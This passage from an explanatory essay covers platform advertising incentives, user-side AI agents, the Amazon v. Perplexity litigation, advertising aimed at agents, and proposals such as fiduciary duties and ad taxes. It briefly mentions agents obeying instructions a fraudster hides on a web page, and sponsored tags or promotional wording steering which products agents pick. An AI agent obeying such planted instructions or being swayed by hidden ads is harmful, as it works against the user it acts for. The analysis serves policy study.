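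On social networks, people also stay because their friends do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used real-money experiments with college students to measure what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. By the usual measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both apps made students better off. The result turned negative when the researchers also counted the harm the apps do to people who don't use them. An early draft gives social exclusion as an example of this harm.

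Suppose an app wastes so much of the nurse's time that she is $10 worse off using it than if it didn't exist. If she quit while her friends stayed, she would miss their plans and be $50 worse off than if the app didn't exist. She would therefore want at least $40 to quit on her own, but she would pay up to $10 for the app to disappear for everyone. The company could cite the $40 as proof of how much she values its service.

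This finding weakens the argument that people who stay must be satisfied. It also changes how to interpret the estimate that the typical Facebook user wanted about $31 to give up the service for a month, since part of that sum may be compensation for being left out. But the students' answers concern whether the apps should exist at all, so they don't show whether a feed ranked by users' preferences would free anyone from the trap. Such a feed could waste less of the nurse's time and still leave her friends unable to quit. Students may also depend on these apps more than older people do.

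The nurse can switch to another AI assistant without persuading her friends to follow, so the threat of users leaving is more serious for OpenAI than for Facebook. That threat may weaken as assistants handle more of her affairs. Dots can already sign in to her accounts on other websites and, for American subscribers, pay for purchases once she confirms them. Someone who has connected her email, calendar, passwords and bank card to one assistant will have a lot to set up again if she moves to another.

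## Whether outside agents or the law can bring it about

The nurse could give her passwords and bank card to an assistant that she controls and no platform company owns. If it read her feeds and did her shopping, it would matter less what Meta or Amazon wanted her to see. People who expect change from outside the incumbents mostly look to this kind of software, called a user-side agent, or to laws that alter what companies gain by favouring advertisers.

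### Agents that work for the user

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents, which a platform company controls and designs for its own benefit, from agent advocates, which act only for the user. Today's platforms mediate between two sides and set the terms on which they can meet, whereas an agent advocate would represent one side, as a lawyer does. It would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so she could see what it did with her data.

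An agent advocate could open the nurse's social networks, pick out the clips from her sister and old friends, and show them to her without the advertisements. It could bring friends who use different messaging services into one group chat, so she wouldn't have to stay on a service just because they do. It could also decide whether an article is worth a few cents, a decision too small for most people to bother with.

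Such an agent could deliver much of what Christiano proposed without requiring Meta to accept the lost revenue. It would still need to identify what the nurse wants on reflection, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has fully solved how to make an agent loyal to its user. But she could tell the agent what she wants in her own words, and a company that charged her for it would not have to satisfy advertisers.

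Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because platform companies already have the users and the data and want a return on the billions they have spent on AI. Meta's Muse, launched the year after they wrote, fits this prediction. Many people may also find a platform's agent more convenient. To change the outcome, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to provide computing power and open models, support common standards for agents, and stop platforms from blocking them. Open models matter because a platform company could license its own model on terms forbidding any use that draws revenue away from the company.

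### Cheaper searching and bargaining

Economists make a related case based on transaction costs, which include the time and effort of finding sellers, comparing offers and agreeing terms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that AI agents could cut these costs dramatically. (One of the five works at Amazon, though they write in their own names.)

For example, suppose shops charge anything from $80 to $120 for the same work shoes, with every price in that range equally likely. If the nurse checks *n* shops, she can expect the cheapest to charge:

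lowest price = $80 + $40/(n + 1)

If checking a shop takes $3 worth of her time, she should check three, because a fourth would lower the expected price by only another $2. She can then expect to pay $90 for the shoes, or $99 including her time. If an agent can check a shop for 10 cents, it should check 19, and the expected price falls to $82, or about $84 including the cost of searching.

Sellers have less reason to pay for the top place in a list if an agent will read all of it. Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist nudges and advertisements that carry no useful information, and think platforms may turn to subscriptions as a result. But easier searching doesn't guarantee low prices. The internet largely failed to make shops charge the same price for the same product, although many economists had expected it to. Sellers can make their prices harder to compare, and if a buyer's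 agent reveals how much the buyer would pay, they can charge that much.

Whether an agent serves its user's preferences depends largely on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues compare agents that users bring to a platform with agents that the platform lends them. A borrowed agent works better with the platform's own systems, but the platform may use it to steer the user. The platform can also slow down or restrict the agents that users bring.

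*The Agentic Economy*, by Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), describes two possible outcomes. In an open "web of agents", any user's agent can deal with any business's agent. In a walled garden, a few companies give agents away and control whom they can deal with, as app stores control apps now. Rothschild and colleagues think some form of paid ranking is very likely wherever a few companies control how agents find sellers. The nurse would no longer see the advertisements, but sellers would pay for a place on the list her agent reads.

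### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent can do any of this only if it can access the services its user needs, and a shop may lose money by letting it in. Suppose Amazon earns $10 from selling a pair of shoes and another $3 from the advertisements a customer sees while shopping. If 100 customers send agents to buy the shoes, Amazon earns $1,000 from the sales alone. If it blocks the agents and 80 of those customers return to shop themselves, it earns $1,040. Blocking pays as long as at least 77 return, so it suits a dominant shop, whose customers are more likely to return, better than a small one.

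Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and browse and buy products. Amazon said Perplexity had disguised the assistant as a human user and put customers' security at risk. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertisements.

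In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that it had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that logged in to people's accounts with their permission but continued after Facebook told it to stop. Her order never took effect, because Perplexity obtained stays while it appealed (Ballard Spahr 2026).

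On 4 August the federal appeals court for the western states overturned the order. According to the staff summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the judges thought it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's agent. They called the agent "a tool, not a person", and relied partly on Comet's sending information from the screen through the user's own device. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that they also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice".

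Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then amended its suit and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on 1 December, a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. These claims could limit the August ruling if the mobile version does more of its work on Perplexity's servers and less on the user's device.

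Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the August ruling gives AI developers some protection. But the judges decided only that Perplexity probably does not break two computer-access laws when a customer sends its agent to Amazon. They did not require Amazon to let the agent in. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, so even an agent from one of the largest platform companies can be shut out of another company's site. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to forbid such blocking, and perhaps to make platforms give authorised agents a direct connection to their data.

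### Unfollow Everything

Facebook stopped a much simpler tool without going to court. In 2020 Louis Barclay, a British developer, released Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that unfollowed all of a user's friends, groups and Pages at once. Facebook already let users unfollow them one at a time. The extension emptied the user's feed, which she could then refill with only the people she chose. In 2021 Facebook's lawyers told Barclay to withdraw the tool, and the company closed his accounts. He took it down rather than risk a lawsuit.

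Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a new version and in May 2024 asked a federal court to declare it lawful. He relied on Section 230, an American law that is best known for protecting platforms from liability for what users post but also protects people who provide tools for filtering content. The judge dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, and did not decide whether the law would protect it.

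Facebook said Barclay had broken its rules against automated use of the site, so the dispute doesn't prove that Facebook was protecting its advertising revenue. But a platform can clearly stop a tool that some of its users want just by threatening the developer. Developers usually can't afford to fight in court, although Perplexity could.

### Why platforms keep agents out

Platforms also have reasons unrelated to advertising for blocking outside agents. An agent that can log in and pay might buy the wrong thing or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden on a web page. On a social network, a user's agent would also read posts that friends had shared with the user but not with the company that made the agent. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of people this way.

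A company that sells a user-side agent may not deserve users' trust either. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action, filed on 27 November, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser kept sending the company the full address of each page people visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the allegation, and the complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising.

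Agents also cost money to serve. In the shoe example, the nurse's agent checks 19 shops and buys from one, so 18 shops serve it pages without making a sale. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and introduced a way for sites to charge them. By then, Anthropic's crawler was reading 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to the sites. But a crawler that gathers pages in bulk is different from an agent that fetches a page because one person asked for it. Bandara and colleagues propose that such an agent should identify itself, get the same access as its user and face a limit on how fast it can request pages.

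An access fee could compensate platforms for both the cost of providing access and the lost advertising. Meta's revenue is about $71 a year per daily user, so an agent that showed an average user her feed without advertisements could cover the loss by paying Meta about $6 a month. The fee would probably be several times higher in the United States and Canada. This is Christiano's bargain, except that Meta would not have to build the better feed. But a platform without close rivals could set the fee high enough to keep agents out.

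### Search defaults

User-side agents also have to reach people who already have an assistant on their phones. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. In September 2025 the court in *United States v. Google* barred the company from making such deals exclusive, whether for search or for its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The judge still let Google pay for default placement and did not make it sell Chrome. He later limited default contracts to one year. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

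These remedies help rivals compete but don't favour the ones that serve users best. Suppose one search company earns $50 a year from each user because it shows many advertisements, and another earns $30 because it shows few. When the contract comes up each year, the first can outbid the second. A phone maker that wants the most money will choose the company with more advertisements, unless its customers care enough to buy a different phone.

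### Advertising to agents

Sellers can also pay to influence an agent once it has access to a platform. *Ads for Agents*, which measured the market in November 2026, identified 173 advertising networks that target agents. Ads are still rare on the servers that supply agents with tools, but the operators of about half the servers that returned any had inserted the ads themselves. A rule that applied only to advertising networks would therefore miss many of these ads.

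The tools often chose advertisements to suit the request. Repeating a question returned nearly the same advertisements, but making it clear that the user wanted to buy something changed many of them. About 42% of the advertisements carried none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, and a common ad-blocking list matched only 4.5% of the links. Disclosure rules generally assume that a person will see the label next to the advertisement, but here the label reaches only the model.

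Shahidi and colleagues are probably too optimistic in expecting agents to resist advertising. *Ads for Agents* cites experiments in which sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording changed which products agents chose. Shahidi and colleagues also expect platforms to try to influence agents, and point out that people already tailor web content to language models. They think companies may offer agents free and fund them with advertising, as they do with search. A company that did this would face the same conflict between serving users and selling advertising that Google and Meta face now. Even a company that began by charging users could later switch to advertising, as Kapoor and colleagues concede.

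### A duty of loyalty

The law could require whoever runs an AI assistant to put its users first. Trustees and lawyers already owe this kind of duty, called a fiduciary duty, because they make important decisions for people who can't easily check on them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that a company is in a similar position when people come to rely on its assistant over weeks or months. The paper offers this as an ethical framework, not a description of current law.

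The duty would cover how a company makes decisions, even when the results are good. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well. Similarly, Lange thinks a company has a conflict of interest when it shapes an assistant to increase retention or revenue, even if no user is harmed. This would make a breach easier to prove, because auditors could find a reward for revenue in the assistant's training records, whereas they might need tens of thousands of conversations to detect a small change in its recommendations.

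Lange treats other measures more leniently. A company may freely optimise for signals that track users' benefit. If it relies on satisfaction ratings that turn out to be misleading, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up button, it is at first only careless. It becomes disloyal if it knows about the problem and doesn't fix it because doing so would reduce engagement.

A company with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant, and by letting outsiders review the training. If neither works, the company must stop the activity. Separating staff may well not be enough, since Google's search and advertising teams were separate in 2019 when advertising executives pressed for more queries. Lange thinks neutralising the conflict is especially hard with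 assistants, because companies can train the model partly to increase engagement.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to an earlier proposal to impose the duty on digital platforms in general. They thought the conflict was built into these companies' business, doubted that anyone could enforce the duty at that scale, and feared that it would displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to assistants that people use over long periods. This limit makes the proposal easier to defend but leaves out the feeds from which Meta earns most of its money. The proposal need not end free access, because Lange allows companies to make a profit, and a company could still sell advertisements as long as the income did not affect how it designed the assistant.

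### A tax on digital advertising

In a March 2023 Project Syndicate article, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a tax on digital advertising. They expected it to reduce companies' temptation to hold people's attention by manipulating their emotions. They also expected the tax, combined with limits on data collection, to encourage subscriptions. They suggested charging a higher rate for content promoted to people under 21 and spending the proceeds on mental health programmes.

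A tax would do little to change a company that cared only about advertising income, because half of a larger sum is still more than half of a smaller one. It matters when the company also cares about something the tax leaves alone. Take the two posts from the earlier example, and suppose that showing post B is worth an extra 0.2 cents because satisfied users are more likely to subscribe one day:

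| What the company counts | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising income | 1.00 cent | 0.67 cents | A |
| Advertising income after a 50% tax | 0.50 cents | 0.33 cents | A |
| Advertising income and future subscriptions | 1.00 cent | 0.87 cents | A |
| The same after a 50% tax on advertising | 0.50 cents | 0.53 cents | B |

The tax also makes it easier for users to pay to avoid advertising. If the nurse valued a better feed at only $30 a year and providing it cost the company $40 in advertising revenue, they could not agree on a fee. A 50% tax would reduce the company's loss to $20, so a $25 fee would leave both better off, although the government would lose $20 in tax revenue.

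The main objection to taxing advertising revenue is that some people would lose free access. Suppose an assistant costs $8 a year to run for a student and earns $10 from showing her advertisements. After a 50% tax the company keeps $5, so it loses $3 by serving her. The risk is smaller for social feeds, which earn much more than they cost to run. Companies can also pass some of the tax on to advertisers, as Google has done with surcharges in several countries.

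Maryland has taxed large companies' digital advertising revenue since 2022, at rates from 2.5% to 10%, and companies have challenged it in court. In the table, the company would show post B only if the rate were above 40%, so a tax like Maryland's might raise money without changing the feed. Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments to break up the largest platforms and let users take their network of friends to a rival, much as people keep a phone number when they change carriers. The nurse could then leave the platform without losing her friends, which the tax would not let her do.

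### Advertising to minors in chatbots

According to Ji and colleagues, Senator Edward Markey asked seven large AI companies in 2026 how they control their advertising. He also proposed the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would stop chatbots from showing advertisements to minors. This would remove the advertising incentive for that group of users, but the bill had not become law when Ji and colleagues wrote in October.

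OpenAI already has its own rule against this, so the ban would cost it little now. But it has loosened its rule on health topics within a year, and a law would prevent it from loosening its rule on teenagers too. A ban would also bind rivals that have made no such promise.

To obey a ban on showing advertisements to minors, a company has to know which users are minors. A strict age check requires adults to show identification or scan their faces to use a chatbot, while a loose one means some children will still see advertisements. Companies might also give teenagers a less capable free assistant because teenagers would bring in no advertising income. Ji and colleagues' finding that a moderate cap can serve users better than a complete ban rests on the same concern. A company could also still try to get teenagers into the habit of using the assistant, since it could show them advertisements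 once they turned 18.

### European rules on feeds and consent

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means automatically analysing someone's data to predict things such as their interests. The usual alternative is a chronological feed. Kapoor and colleagues consider the act a model for regulating platforms, but doubt that the United States will follow it.

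People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when Meta tested chronological feeds, so the company has a reason to make such feeds inconvenient to use. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because its apps kept returning users to the feed based on profiling. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed, and Meta said it would appeal.

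The rule does little for someone who wants a feed based on her reflective preferences, because Christiano's method predicts what each user would say about each post, which is a form of profiling. The nurse therefore has a right to a feed that ignores what Meta has learned about her, but not to one that uses this knowledge for her benefit.

Another European law, the Digital Markets Act, restricts how the largest platforms combine people's data for advertising. Meta had made Europeans choose between paying for an ad-free version and accepting personalised advertisements. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for not also offering an equivalent service that used less of their data, as the law requires. Meta later agreed to offer such an option from January 2026.

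Meta says that personalised advertising pays for its free services. The rule lets it keep showing advertisements, so free access can continue, but it will probably earn less from each one. If less personalised advertisements sell for 60% of the usual price, Meta has to show 67% more of them to earn the same amount. When Meta first offered less personalised advertisements in Europe, in November 2024, it made some of them impossible to skip for several seconds, so users who chose to share less data had to spend more time on those advertisements.
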